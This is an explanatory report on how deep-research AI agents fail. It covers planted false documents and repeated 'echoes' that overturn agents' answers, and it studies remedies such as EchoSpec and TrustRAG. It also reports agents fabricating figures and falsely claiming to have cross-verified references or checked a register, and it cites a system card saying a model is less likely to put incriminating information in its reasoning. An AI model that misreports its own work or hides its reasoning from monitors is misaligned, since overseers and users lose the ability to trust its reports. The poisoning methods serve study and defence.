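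Reddit supplied more than half of the user-generated pages that each open agent retrieved. Agents also used the same pages repeatedly for different questions. OmniThink retrieved one product-comparison video for 11 questions, and Google's agent cited one video about cancelling Xfinity, an American internet service, 19 times. A user who rewords a question and gets the same answer may therefore be getting it from the same page.

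These percentages don't apply to research in general, because Zhang and colleagues chose subjects on which people often seek advice from one another, such as restaurants, dating apps and cancelling subscriptions. Questions about weight-loss supplements produced almost no recurring user-generated pages, which the researchers attribute to competition from other sources, such as health authorities' websites. Permit questions might produce similar results if the agency publishes ordinary web pages, but user posts may face little competition if the agency's records are behind a search form.

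Citing Reddit also isn't necessarily a mistake, since it is an appropriate source for what customers complain about. The count doesn't separate such citations from those that cite a post to establish an official fact, as OpenAI's agent did when it used Reddit for information on excess deaths in the UK.

*Evaluation Sheet for Deep Research* (Azime, Belay and Tonja, 2025) describes a small test from early 2025 in which OpenAI's and Google's agents surveyed research on language technology in Ethiopia, Nigeria and Kenya. The researchers compared the results with published surveys. Both agents listed Facebook and Reddit links among their sources, which are harder to justify in academic work. The agents also relied mostly on survey papers and summaries instead of the original research, and the researchers found newer and better work with an ordinary Google search.

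However, Azime and colleagues judged the rate of misinformation "not significantly high". Weak sources can be right, and summaries of papers often are. The test covered only three countries, and the researchers graded the reports themselves. The test also can't show whether OpenAI's agent had improved by the time Zhang and colleagues found almost no such citations, because the questions in the two studies were so different.

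### A direct answer beside the true records

*DRNoise* (2026) tests what an agent does when a weak source contradicts a strong one, which citation counts don't show. It uses 100 tasks built on invented business records. In one, the agent must name the supplier that held a current safety certificate on 31 March 2024 and delivered all three of its March shipments on time. To find the answer, Brindle Components, the agent has to combine a supplier directory, certificate records and delivery times. A second set of records, covering payments and arrivals at the gate, leads to the same answer.

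The researchers ran each task twice. The second time, they kept all the true records and added one document that directly stated a wrong answer, in this case a short trade-magazine review that named Orison Fabrication. Northfield's case has the same structure, since the agent must combine a permit with a company filing to learn the truth, but it can read "no permit" in one sentence of a news story.

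| Model | Correct without the false document | Correct with it | Correct answers that switched to the false one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.3% | 26.0% | 72.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.7% | 15.7% | 80.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.7% | 1.0% | 98.1% |
| MiMo v2.5 | 82.0% | 1.0% | 96.3% |

These four models ran in the same simple search agent and lost between 66 and 88 percentage points. GPT-5.4 lost 48 points, from 70% to 22%, in a different research agent, MiroFlow. That drop is smaller partly because MiroFlow started lower. The researchers ran MiroFlow only once.

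The agents had usually found some of the true records. With the false document present, GPT-5.4 retrieved at least one true record in all 100 tasks, but its average number of searches fell from 7.1 to 4.5. It retrieved a complete set of records in 16 tasks, compared with 45 without the false document. *DRNoise* calls this "verification inertia", meaning that an agent with a direct answer doesn't do enough to find the records that would test that answer, or to compare the answer with them.

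The term covers two failures. In one of the three runs the researchers examined closely, the agent stopped before it had enough evidence to settle the question. In the other two, it had already received records that refuted the false answer but gave that answer anyway. Three runs are too few to show which failure is more common, but another experiment suggests that missing evidence matters more. When the researchers gave GPT-5.4 all the records along with the false document, so that it didn't need to search, it answered 91 of the 100 tasks correctly.

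*DRNoise* also gives a formula for how stopping early can defeat an otherwise perfect agent. Suppose the agent needs *m* more steps to refute a false answer, always succeeds at a step if it tries, and has a probability *s* of stopping before each one. Then

> P(agent gives the false answer) = 1 − (1 − *s*)ᵐ

In Northfield's case, the agent might need to learn that Larkspur is a subsidiary, find Larkspur's permit and confirm that it covers the turbines. If the agent has a 20% chance of stopping before each of these three steps, it will give the wrong answer 1 − 0.8³ ≈ 49% of the time. A larger search allowance wouldn't help, because the search limit isn't what makes it stop. The formula is simplified, since real agents also fail at the steps themselves, but it explains why answers that require several records are so vulnerable.

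The false document's apparent source made some difference. When the researchers presented the false claim as a hedged, anonymous forum post, GPT-5.4 switched to it in 54% of the tasks it had previously got right. The figure was 84% for the trade review and 83% for an official audit report. Believing an anonymous post over half the time, with the records available, is a clearer failure than believing an audit report, which might well be correct outside a test.

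A general request to verify evidence raised GPT-5.4's score with the false document from 12% to 28%. Two sets of instructions that told it to distinguish summaries from underlying records raised it to 64% and 67%, so the model could do much of the necessary checking when told what to check. However, those instructions warned it about the exact trap in the test, and they would probably help less against errors that nobody had anticipated.

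### Eight copies of a false claim

*DRNoise* adds one false document, but a false claim on the web often has many copies. *EchoSpec* (Yang, Zeng and Li, 2026) varied the number of copies. The agents searched 21 million passages from Wikipedia, received three passages per search and could search up to four times. Each of the 1,114 test questions required facts from more than one article. For example, one question was when the person William Flannery worked for as an architect entered the publishing business. Flannery's article names William Randolph Hearst, and Hearst's article gives the year as 1887.

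For each question, a language model wrote short passages that stated a wrong answer without support, such as 1890 for Hearst. The researchers added one, three or eight of them to the collection and left the original articles in place. They also made otherwise identical versions with the correct answer, so an agent couldn't tell true passages from false ones by style.

A single false echo overturned 29% to 48% of the answers that agents had got right without echoes, and eight overturned 58% to 73%. Larger models did no better. A model with 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) gave in to eight false echoes 63% of the time, compared with 61% for one with 7 billion. Eight true echoes raised accuracy from 17–26% to 48–57%, so the agents were apparently following the echoes whether they were true or false.

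Search-R1, an openly available agent trained with reinforcement learning to search, also stopped searching earlier when it received echoes. It averaged about 2.5 searches per question without echoes and 1.9 with eight, whether the echoes were true or false. On the Hearst question, it searched once, received three echoes giving 1890, and stopped without ever searching for Hearst.

The next table covers questions that each agent answered correctly without echoes. It shows how often the agent retrieved the primary passage and how often it gave the false answer with and without that passage.

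| Agent | Retrieved it, 1 echo | Retrieved it, 8 echoes | False answer after retrieving it, 8 echoes | False answer after missing it, 8 echoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 52.6% | 20.1% | 30.8% | 69.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B with ordinary search training | 72.0% | 31.2% | 33.7% | 81.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B with a penalty for wrong answers | 65.4% | 22.1% | 24.5% | 84.5% |

As the number of echoes rose from one to eight, the share of runs that reached the primary passage fell from 53–72% to 20–31%. Agents that did reach it gave the false answer 27–39% of the time with one echo and 25–34% with eight. Yang and colleagues conclude that echoes work mainly by keeping agents from reaching the primary evidence, since agents weigh evidence well once they have it.

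That conclusion needs two qualifications. First, the questions on which an agent found the evidence despite eight echoes may have been easier, which would make agents look better at weighing evidence than they are. Second, when the researchers forced Search-R1 to search at least three times and hid passages it had already seen, it reached the primary passage 29.5% of the time, up from 13.3%, but still adopted the false answer 55.5% of the time when there were eight echoes. Some of its extra searches looked for the false answer, and it sometimes followed the echoes even after retrieving the true one. An agent therefore has to find the primary document and also give it more weight than eight pages that repeat the same claim.

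### How search training removes abstention

Standard reinforcement learning made the agents less likely to abstain, or decline to answer, when they lacked evidence. Yang and colleagues tested this by deleting the passages that contained the answer. Qwen2.5-7B abstained on 47% of these questions before search training, but within 100 training steps the figure fell to between 3% and 14%.

The reward used in ordinary search training explains the change. The agent gets 1 point for an answer that exactly matches the correct one and 0 for anything else, including an abstention, so even a wild guess never scores worse than abstaining. Every training question also has an answer, so abstaining is never the correct response during training.

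Every model in the test abstained only 5 to 10 percentage points more often when the evidence was missing than when it was available, so much of the untrained model's 47% abstention rate came from general caution. Training removed that caution but didn't teach the agent when caution was appropriate.

### Training an agent to look past the echoes

Yang and colleagues' method, EchoSpec, has two stages. In the first, a larger model receives hints about which articles lead to the answer and produces example searches. The researchers keep searches in which the model reaches the primary passage, or abstains after at least three attempts if the passage is missing. They then remove the hints and train the smaller model to imitate these searches.

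In the second stage, the agent practises on altered versions of the Wikipedia collection. Some contain true echoes, false echoes or extra copies of the primary passage, so the right answer stays the same. In others, the researchers change the answer in the primary passage, and the agent must report the new one, or delete the passage, and the agent must abstain. The reward is

- 1 for a correct answer after retrieving the primary passage, or for abstaining when it is missing
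- 0.25 for a correct answer without retrieving it
- 0 for abstaining when an answer was available
- −λ for anything else, with λ set at 0.1.

The agent also earns a bonus for retrieving the primary passage and the articles that lead to it, whatever it then answers.

The size of λ determines how sure the agent should be before it answers. If it has the primary passage and its answer has a probability *p* of being right, answering earns *p* − λ(1 − *p*) on average, and abstaining earns 0. Answering is better when

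> *p* > λ ÷ (1 + λ)

With λ at 0.1, that threshold is about 9%. Without the primary passage, a correct answer earns 0.25, and the threshold rises to 0.1 ÷ 0.35, or about 29%. A regulatory researcher would want far more certainty. Requiring 90% with the primary passage would mean setting λ at 9. Yang and colleagues tested penalties up to 0.2 in a simpler version of the training and found that higher penalties led to more abstention but fewer correct answers.

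The table compares three versions of Qwen2.5-7B. The retrieval figures are lower than in the previous table because they include questions that the agents got wrong even without echoes.

| Result | Before search training | Ordinary search training | EchoSpec |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers overturned by 8 false echoes | 58.8% | 67.7% | 28.9% |
| Primary passage retrieved, 8 false echoes | 7.1% | 15.9% | 25.8% |
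| Questions answered correctly, 8 false echoes | 5.5% | 8.1% | 16.7% |
| Abstained when the primary passage was missing | 49.2% | 1.4% | 37.6% |

EchoSpec halved the effect of the echoes and more than tripled the share of runs that reached the evidence. On the Hearst question, the agent searched for Flannery, learned that he had worked for Hearst, searched for Hearst and found 1887. The training produced similar resistance to echoes in a smaller Qwen model and in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. The resistance also persisted with two search engines that the agents had not trained on. On seven ordinary question sets, the share of Qwen2.5-7B's attempted answers that were right rose from 41.1% to 47.1%.

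Even so, the trained agent answered only one question in six correctly when it faced eight false echoes. Its abstentions also depended too little on whether the evidence was present. It abstained on 37.6% of questions when the evidence was missing and 27.8% when it was present. Echoes written by the language model that had written its training examples overturned 19% of its correct answers, compared with 39% for echoes written by a different model.

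A simpler approach is to filter the search results. TrustRAG, which groups similar passages and removes suspicious ones, cut the share of overturned answers to 22.8% without any training, a lower share than with EchoSpec alone. However, the agent then reached the primary passage in only 11.4% of runs, because removing repeated claims doesn't make it search for the passage they displaced. Combining TrustRAG with the trained agent reduced the share of overturned answers to 12.8%.

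All of these agents are far smaller than the models behind commercial products, and they could see at most 12 passages per question, so the percentages are weak evidence about current products. But a commercial agent that reads only the top results for "Northfield air permit" could fail in the same way.

### When the false document arrives

An agent writing a full research report has more time to discover a mistake, and *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents use that time. For each of 100 research tasks, the researchers invented a false conclusion and wrote documents supporting it, in the style of papers, news articles, blogs or social media posts. They added these documents to the material that two open research agents, DeerFlow and WebThinker, could retrieve, and ran each agent on three models. A report failed only if it adopted the false conclusion,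 so a report that mentioned the conclusion and rejected it passed.

Without the documents, no report reached the false conclusion. With one document, 54.7% did. Timing mattered a great deal:

| When the agent received the false material | Reports that adopted the false conclusion |
|---|---|
| Before the research began | 40.5% |
| While the agent was gathering evidence | 44.2% |
| Just before it wrote the report | 85.5% |

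Later research seems to give an agent a chance to contradict or discard a false claim, but a claim it reads at the end goes untested. Suppose an agent working on the Northfield question finds the permit early, then reads one last news story before writing. These results suggest that a false claim in that story could do more damage than one the agent read at the start.

Adding more documents made little difference. The failure rate peaked at 61.0% with three documents and was 58.3% with five. In *EchoSpec*, by contrast, eight echoes did much more harm than one, perhaps because eight can fill most of the 12 passages that Yang and colleagues' agents could see. DeerFlow and WebThinker received ten results for every query and could keep searching, so a few extra documents displaced much less. Copies may do most of their harm by crowding out other evidence. If so, they would matter most on obscure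 questions with few relevant pages.

A document's style mattered more than the standing of the institution it named. Agents adopted the false conclusion in 61.0% of reports when it came from an apparent academic paper and in 37.5% when it came from a social media post. Among documents styled as papers, the rate was 61.0% when the named institution had high authority and 46.2% when it had low authority. Agents therefore trust posts less than papers, but they judge by appearance, which anyone can imitate.

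Google's research agent also adopted the false conclusion, in 27% of reports when given one document and 54% when given three. Zhu and colleagues couldn't alter its web search, so they supplied the documents as the user's files. An agent has some reason to rely on files from its user, so these rates might be lower if it found the same documents on the web.

The models could recognise the documents as false. Zhu and colleagues kept a document only if five models with search tools, including the three that ran the agents, all judged it misleading. Those three models still accepted the claims when they appeared in the middle of a longer task. As in *DRNoise*, agents often failed to do a check they were capable of.

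Zhu and colleagues tried two remedies on DeerFlow: an instruction to treat information as unverified until a primary source or independent evidence confirmed it, and a second agent that checked the finished report claim by claim. Without either, 60–76% of reports adopted the false conclusion, depending on the model. The instruction reduced this to 37–57%, the second agent to 20–58%, and both together to 15–62%. For the weakest model, Intern-S1-Pro, the combination worked slightly worse than either remedy alone. The second agent searched the same material as the first, so it could find the false document again and accept it as confirmation.

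### A company profile with nothing behind it

A single false page can mislead if no other page covers the subject. ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, came across a website for Brownsville Energy Storage Terminals while reporting on a Texas businessman. He had incorporated the company, but the website described a global business with more than 850 employees and storage for 28 million barrels of oil.

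ProPublica's reporters looked for evidence outside the website to confirm its claims. They found no trace of the executives they searched for. The Texas telephone numbers were dead, and other web pages listed them as belonging to a baklava caterer, a taxi service and a doctor's office. The site's code contained a message left by an AI website builder, and the site's address dated from that year. ProPublica concluded that everything on the site appeared to be fictional, but it could not establish who had made it or why.

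Google's AI Overview, the summary above ordinary search results, had repeated the profile as fact. When a reporter searched for an award that the website mentioned, the summary listed the company among recent winners. An AI Overview isn't a research agent, so the case doesn't show that an agent would have made the same mistake. An agent could have done some of the reporters' checks, such as looking up the telephone numbers. But it would have had to decide to do so when the website already gave a complete answer.

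Google told ProPublica that there might be no high-quality information for uncommon search terms. Regulatory questions often involve such terms. Few people have searched for a company like Larkspur Generation LLC, so a single invented page about it could easily rank first. A corporate register would show that the company exists, as it did for Brownsville Energy Storage Terminals, and an agent could wrongly take this as support for the rest of the page.

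### When only informal sources exist

Excluding informal sources altogether would be a mistake. Residents may hear turbines running weeks before an inspector visits, and a worker may describe a leak that no agency has recorded. When Zhang and colleagues removed user-generated content from what the agents retrieved, the reports got worse. For some of the reports' subjects, such as what happens when a customer tries to cancel a service, other customers may be the best source.

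For official records, a social media post is usually more useful as a lead than as proof. It may contain a permit number, a photograph of a public notice or the name of a subsidiary. An agent can use these details to search the register, and loses only one search if the post is wrong.

The agent can also report a post accurately when it has no better source. If a resident wrote, "I searched the state register for Northfield and found nothing," an agent that can't open the register could quote the statement with the resident's name and the date. But the residents in the example posted only that the turbines had no permit, so an agent can't tell from their posts which name they searched for.

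## Where in the process an unsupported claim enters

A claim can become more authoritative as it moves through a research agent, even if the agent learns nothing new about it. The rumour that Northfield Power had no permit could reach a report like this:

| Stage | What the agent writes or reads | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | "Find out how long Northfield ran its turbines without a permit" | A guess |
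| Search query | "Northfield turbines operating without permit" | The same guess |
| Search excerpt | "The turbines have no air permit, residents say" | The residents' posts, repeated by a reporter |
| Note | "No air permit (local news)" | The excerpt |
| Report | "Northfield had no air permit before 1 June 2026," with a link to the story | The note |

The agent gained evidence only when it read the excerpt, and it learned only that residents had made the claim. The note left out that the claim came from residents, and the report presented it as a finding. The report also added a date taken from the user's question, not from the story.

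No single step looks unreasonable, but the agent treats its own earlier output as evidence.

A reader can't tell from the report alone where the claim changed. Researchers have looked for that point in finished reports, the trajectories of commercial agents and the internal logs of open-source ones, with different results.

### Failures in finished reports

*How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (Zhang, Zhu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) sorts the failures in about 1,000 reports. The team, who work at the phone maker OPPO, also built a benchmark called FINDER. Its 100 tasks are based on those of DeepResearch Bench, but experts rewrote the questions to specify details such as length and format. They also wrote 419 checklist items, three to five per task, describing what a good report should contain.

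The team developed its list of failures, called DEFT, using grounded theory, a social science method in which researchers derive categories from their material. It used five language models from different companies to identify and name failures in the records of nine agents. After merging similar names and dropping rare ones, the team had 51 concepts. Three experts then labelled samples of the records in three rounds, discussed their disagreements and arrived at 14 failure modes in three groups. When the team tried the list on 36 records from two other agents, it found no new failure modes.

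| Group | Share of failures | Two most common modes |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 28.14% | Shallow analysis (11.09%), misunderstanding the request (10.55%) |
| Retrieval | 33.10% | Gathering too little outside information (16.30%), failing to verify (8.72%) |
| Generation | 38.76% | Fabrication (18.95%), wrong style or format (10.73%) |

These are shares of all failures, not of reports, and they hide large differences between agents. The paper gives each agent a score for each group,

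> *S* = *N* × cos(*E* ÷ *N* × π/2)

where *E* is the number of failures and *N* is the number of tasks, which is 100. Working backwards from the scores gives the number of failures:

| Agent | Reasoning | Retrieval | Generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 29 | 15 | 29 |
| Kimi K2 | 23 | 38 | 87 |
| o4-mini deep research | 23 | 46 | 70 |
| o3 deep research | 47 | 74 | 71 |
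| Perplexity Deep Research | 66 | 59 | 80 |

Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 had few failures in reasoning but many in writing. OpenAI's o3 agent failed about as often in retrieval as in writing, so the same fix wouldn't help both agents equally.

The paper's main example of fabrication also comes from Kimi K2. In an essay on three investors, the agent wrote that Duan Yongping's family fund had earned an audited return of 30.2% a year from 2003 to 2023. The researchers think the agent probably made this up, because such data on a private investor are generally not public. That reasoning shows that a reader couldn't verify the figure, but not that it is false. However, the essay contained several other precise details that outsiders could hardly have known, including how many weeks Duan had taken to build a position in Apple shares.

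In another task, the user wanted original research papers on AI in psychotherapy, not reviews. The agent listed 24 references and added the unverified claim that "all references have been cross-verified and meet the specified requirements". Several links were dead or led to entries that did not exist, and some of the genuine references were reviews or commentaries.

DEFT's groups don't always show where an error began. Perplexity's agent planned a report on corrosion inhibitors with 11 chapters, based on statistics from publication databases. It found that it couldn't reach the databases, but kept the plan and filled the chapters with material it had generated itself. The researchers class this as rigid planning, a failure of reasoning, although the reader would see invented content, as in the investment essay.

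Some labels may also be wrong. The language models wrote an analysis of each record before naming its failures, and the paper prints one by Gemini 2.5 Pro. That analysis says an agent invented "future events" because the agent wrote that two software plugins had been archived in July 2025, but that date had passed by the time the paper came out in December 2025. Gemini cited no source and probably relied on its training data. Human experts and a related model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, largely agreed on which group a failure belonged to (0.82 and 0.85 for two agents, where 1 is perfect agreement), but they could agree that a statement looks fabricated without either having checked it.

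### Errors in the steps before the report

DeepHalluBench, a benchmark from January 2026, examines the agent's whole trajectory. It classifies errors by whether they occurred in planning or in summarising, and by whether they are explicit (in something the agent wrote) or implicit (in something the agent left out).

| | Planning | Summarising |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit | The agent runs a search that strays from the question, repeats earlier work or builds on an invented claim | The agent writes a claim that no page supports, or credits it to the wrong page |
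| Implicit | The agent ignores a condition, such as "before 1 June" | The agent overlooks important evidence, such as the permit, and uses less relevant pages |

The researchers' software divided each trajectory into single actions and claims, and each question into single conditions. A sample of 20 trajectories averaged 155 actions and 286 claims each. For each claim, the software split the pages into blocks of 15 sentences, chose up to five relevant blocks and judged whether any supported the claim. An intermediate claim without support could pass if it was a reasonable inference or next step from what the agent had already established. Under that rule, "the permit may be under another name, so I should check the register" wouldn't count as an error.

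The software correctly judged 95.2% of claims about Wikipedia and 87.3% of scientific claims in existing collections with known answers. Two people also checked its work on the 20 trajectories and found discrepancies in 71% of the items they reviewed in the first round and about 4% in the third. The 4% figure may be too low, because the researchers used the same audit to improve the software's instructions.

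The benchmark's 100 questions were chosen because they had caused many errors in two other agents, so the results measure performance in a stress test rather than in ordinary use. Lower scores are better.

| System | Unsupported or misattributed claims | Overlooked evidence | Faulty actions | Ignored conditions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.231 | 0.237 | 0.020 | 0.107 | 0.149 |
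| OpenAI | 0.221 | 0.312 | 0.046 | 0.040 | 0.155 |
| Gemini | 0.217 | 0.279 | 0.017 | 0.187 | 0.175 |
| Salesforce | 0.323 | 0.100 | 0.029 | 0.288 | 0.185 |
| Perplexity | 0.222 | 0.394 | 0.031 | 0.187 | 0.208 |
| Grok | 0.274 | 0.482 | Not visible | Not visible | Not available |

All the systems whose plans were visible took few faulty actions, but every system often wrote claims that the pages it retrieved didn't support. Salesforce's open-source agent overlooked the least evidence, probably because it retrieved a narrower set of pages and had less evidence to miss.

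Fifty questions, half the total, were written to have short, definite answers, but the researchers altered 25 of them so that no answer existed. Salesforce's agent correctly reported "no answer" for 80% of the altered questions. But it gave that response to 80% of all 50, so it must have given it to 80% of the answerable ones too. The researchers credit the agents from OpenAI and Perplexity with telling the two types apart. Their figures support this for OpenAI's agent, which reported "no answer" for 28% of the altered questions and 16% of the answerable ones, but not for Perplexity's, which did so for 32% of the altered questions and 52% of the answerable ones.

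#### Evidence that arrives early or often

In the agents from Google and OpenAI, more than 57% of the errors that led to further errors occurred in the first third of the trajectory. Salesforce's agent made more of its errors late. When an agent got a short answer wrong, the first decisive mistake was usually an invented claim in an intermediate summary. A note that said "the agency confirmed there was no permit" would be an invented claim, but "No air permit (local news)" isn't, because the story does contain that claim.

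Agents also used less of what they found as the research went on, even though the retrieved pages improved. This seems to conflict with Zhu and colleagues' finding that false documents did the most damage when they appeared just before the agent wrote its report. Perhaps agents neglect ordinary search results late in a run but still act on a document that directly states a conclusion.

Repetition also affected which passages the agents used. The researchers grouped retrieved passages by topic and found that the groups the agents used were larger than those they ignored. For Gemini, used groups averaged 4.0 passages and ignored groups averaged 2.5. Because larger groups might have been more relevant, a later version of the study compared groups of nearly equal relevance. The smaller ones were still more likely to go unused in all six systems.

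In the Northfield case, both habits would favour the news stories over the permit. A better language model might not help much. When the researchers replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in Salesforce's agent and reran 20 questions, the agent's tendency to favour early and repeated evidence hardly changed.

### Tracing an error to one component

Many research agents are made up of several agents. One component summarises search results, another writes notes from the summaries, and an orchestrator assigns the work and assembles the final report. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) traced each error to the component that introduced it. They studied three open-source systems, Nvidia's AI-Q, MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit, on 20 tasks from DeepResearch Bench.

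The method compares each sentence with the material that the component received, not with the original web pages. A language model searches that material for passages that support the sentence and then applies four tests in order. The sentence gets the label of the first test it fails.

| Error | Test | How it could happen with Northfield |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | Do the passages fully support the sentence? | The notes quote residents, but the report says that the agency confirmed their claim |
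| Uncited input reliance | Do they still support it without the passages that have no citation? | The report repeats a line from a note that gives no source |
| Uncited output | Does the sentence have a citation? | The note cites the permit, but the report gives the date without a citation |
| Insufficient citations | Do the passages whose citations the sentence kept support it on their own? | The report says that Northfield's subsidiary held the permit, but cites only the permit and not the company filing |

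To trace an error, the software starts with a faulty sentence in the report and tests the orchestrator. If the orchestrator passes, the software tests the component that wrote the supporting passage, and keeps working backward until a component fails or it reaches an original page. On 50 sentences from AI-Q, the software gave the same label as human reviewers 76% of the time, so individual labels are less reliable than the overall pattern.

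The first four rows of the next table show how often each component made a mistake in the sentences that needed a citation. The last row covers only the errors that reached the final report.

| Component | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search summaries | 62.0% | 0.9% | 14.9% |
| Researcher's notes | 70.8% | 46.6% | 50.0% |
| Reporter's draft | No such component | 61.6% | No such component |
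| Orchestrator | 30.9% | 16.8% | 92.5% |
| Final errors traced to the orchestrator | 84.7% | 52.6% | 100.0% |

Components that summarised one page at a time did best. AI-Q's search summaries each covered several pages and were wrong far more often, although the excerpts that its search tool copied from pages had problems only 3.8% of the time.

In AI-Q and MS-Agent, the orchestrator was more reliable than the components that wrote notes and drafts, and it made different mistakes. Hallucinations made up 79% of the errors by AI-Q's researcher but 31% of those by its orchestrator, which more often lost or mismatched citations. None of the errors sampled from MS-Agent's orchestrator were hallucinations, but its reports sometimes cited a note's internal code, which means nothing to a reader.

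Hirsch and colleagues suspect that this contrast comes from the models rather than the orchestrator's position, but they did not test this by swapping the models. AI-Q and MS-Agent give the orchestrator a stronger model than the components below it. TrajectoryKit uses one small model throughout, and hallucinations accounted for most of its errors at every stage. Its orchestrator often attached an invented statistic to a real source.

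An orchestrator can be more accurate than its helpers and still get most of the blame, because it writes the final text and can discard bad notes. The method also shifts blame towards the orchestrator, because the software works backward from the report and stops at the first component that failed. If a researcher invents a claim and the orchestrator then drops the citation, the software assigns the whole error to the orchestrator.

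### An invention that every later component copied

The closest documented parallel to the Northfield example comes from AI-Q's logs. A search tool summarised news about a US Space Force office that coordinates work in the region between the Earth and the Moon. The tool added a claim that the office would put its tracking data into joint databases, which was not in any of the underlying pages. The researcher copied the claim into its notes with the URLs of real articles. The orchestrator then reported "plans to integrate tracking data into shared SSA databases" (SSA, or space situational awareness, is the tracking of objects in space) and cited three articles.

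The researcher and the orchestrator each passed their own test because each accurately repeated what it received. The only error was in the first summary, but later steps added citations to the claim before it reached the reader.

Vague wording can also hide an invention. In another run, the researcher made up a procedure for scheduling changes to a group of cloud servers, including commands that don't appear in the official documentation it cited. The orchestrator reduced this to a general remark about scheduled limits and kept the citation. This removed the commands, which would soon have revealed the problem to a user who tried them.

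### Whether better search would be enough

The three studies place the main problem at different points in the process partly because they examined different things. DEFT describes what is wrong with a report and mostly has to infer the cause. DeepHalluBench examines intermediate claims, but only those that a commercial product displays, so Grok's planning scores are missing. Hirsch and colleagues had complete logs, but only for open-source systems, and they didn't count text in tables.

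All three found many errors that occurred after the agent had obtained information. DEFT's retrieval group overstates the importance of search because it includes failures to combine or verify what the agent found. Better search would most directly address one failure mode, gathering too little outside information, which accounts for 16.30% of failures. Reports with this failure also tended to contain fabrication, so better search might prevent some of that too. But even if it eliminated both modes, about 65% of the failures would remain.

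One of Google's reports in FINDER shows why. The agent was estimating the Chinese urban rail market for carbon contact strips, which collect electric current for trains. It found and cited a 2023 paper on how these strips wore out on a metro line in Guangzhou. For its calculation, though, it assumed a replacement rate from a 2017 report on high-speed railways instead of taking one from the more relevant metro paper.

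Hirsch and colleagues improved AI-Q's citations without changing its search. In separate experiments, they gave the orchestrator excerpts copied from the pages instead of the researcher's notes, and told it not to use information without citations. The share of sentences whose citations supported them rose from 64.5% to 69.7% with the excerpts and to 69.6% with the instruction, while the overall quality of the reports stayed about the same. The gains are uncertain because each figure has a standard error of three to four points. The instruction was also more effective against missing citations than against hallucinations, which rose from about 30% to 40% of the orchestrator's remaining errors.

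Careful handling of the evidence isn't enough for Northfield either. An agent that reads only the news story, notes "no air permit" and cites the story would pass all four of Hirsch and colleagues' tests, because they are designed on the assumption that the material a component receives is accurate. The claim would also pass DeepHalluBench, because a retrieved page supports it.

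## Why reports sound certain

A report on Northfield might give the permit's issue date as 14 August 2026, when the real date is 14 April. The sentence reads the same whether the agent misread the permit or made up the date. If the report adds "confirmed in the state register", readers will trust the date more, even if the agent never opened the register.

### Three faults that look alike

A false date can be a sincere error, where the agent checked a suitable source but got the wrong result, or a guess that the agent wrote down as a fact. "Confirmed in the state register" may be a third fault, a false claim to have checked. The trajectory can usually show which of these happened.

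| Fault | Sentence in the report | What the trajectory shows |
|---|---|---|
| Sincere error | "The state issued the permit on 14 August." | The agent opened the permit and noted the date as 14 August |
| Guess stated as fact | "The state issued the permit on 14 August." | No page or note gives a date of issue |
| False claim of checking | "I confirmed the date in the state register." | The agent never reached the register |

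Only the third fault always involves misreporting the agent's own work. The first two sentences are about the permit, so anyone who has the permit can show that they are wrong. The third is about what the agent did, and it would be false even if the date were right. A reader therefore can't check it against the permit, just as nobody could tell from the references themselves whether an agent had "cross-verified" them.

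When the trajectory isn't available, running the question again can help to separate guesses from errors. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn. Answers that change from run to run suggest guessing, whereas an agent that misreads a blurred permit will probably misread it the same way again. But a model can also repeat the same guess, so a stable answer doesn't rule out guessing.

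A false claim of checking may be a mistake rather than a lie. When OpenAI had outsiders probe its 2025 research agent for weaknesses, they found cases where the model's written reasoning described access to tools it did not have. An agent that reasons like this might report a search it never ran because it is mistaken about its own abilities. It would be stronger evidence of deception if the agent noted that a register had failed to load and then reported having searched it.

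Such notes may become rarer. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra can control its written reasoning better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. A log of searches and page requests is better evidence if the software around the model records it automatically.

### What calibration measures

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right. Suppose an agent answers 100 questions. It claims 90% confidence in 60 of its answers, of which 42 (70%) are right, and 60% confidence in the other 40, of which 22 (55%) are right. A common way to measure the mismatch is to average the gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each group:

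> calibration error = 0.6 × (90 − 70) + 0.4 × (60 − 55) = 14 percentage points

The agent's accuracy is 64%. If it had claimed 64% confidence in every answer, its calibration error would be zero, but its confidence would no longer help a reader choose which answers to check first.

An agent's score on a search test is weak evidence of whether it knows when it is wrong. OpenAI's BrowseComp, from 2025, has 1,266 questions with short answers that are hard to find but easy to verify. *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025) reports that the question writers confirmed that existing models, including an early version of OpenAI's research agent, could not answer them. An agent that gets half of such questions right is well calibrated if it claims 50% confidence, but has a calibration error of 40 points if it claims 90%.

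More recently, *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) compared three ways of prompting agents for their confidence. With all three, the stated confidence was still consistently higher than the success rate. The scores were useful for ranking, because a finding with 90% confidence was generally more likely to be right than one with 60%. A developer can correct for the overconfidence by checking past answers. If answers with a stated confidence of 90% were right 70% of the time, the product can display 70% instead.

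Searching the web may make the problem worse. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) found that tools affect calibration differently depending on their type, and that evidence-gathering tools such as web search systematically make agents overconfident. It links this overconfidence to noise in search results. In the Northfield case, every news story the agent reads could make it more confident without bringing it closer to the permit.

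The two earlier results on overconfidence seem to disagree, but only FutureSearch checked whether answers were right. It already knew the correct answers, so it could see when a confident statement was wrong, and it found OpenAI's agent overconfident. DeepTRACE classed fewer than 20% of answers from research modes as overconfident, but its figure can't measure calibration because it did not assess correctness. For example, an agent that writes "the evidence suggests that Northfield had no permit" sounds cautious but is still wrong.

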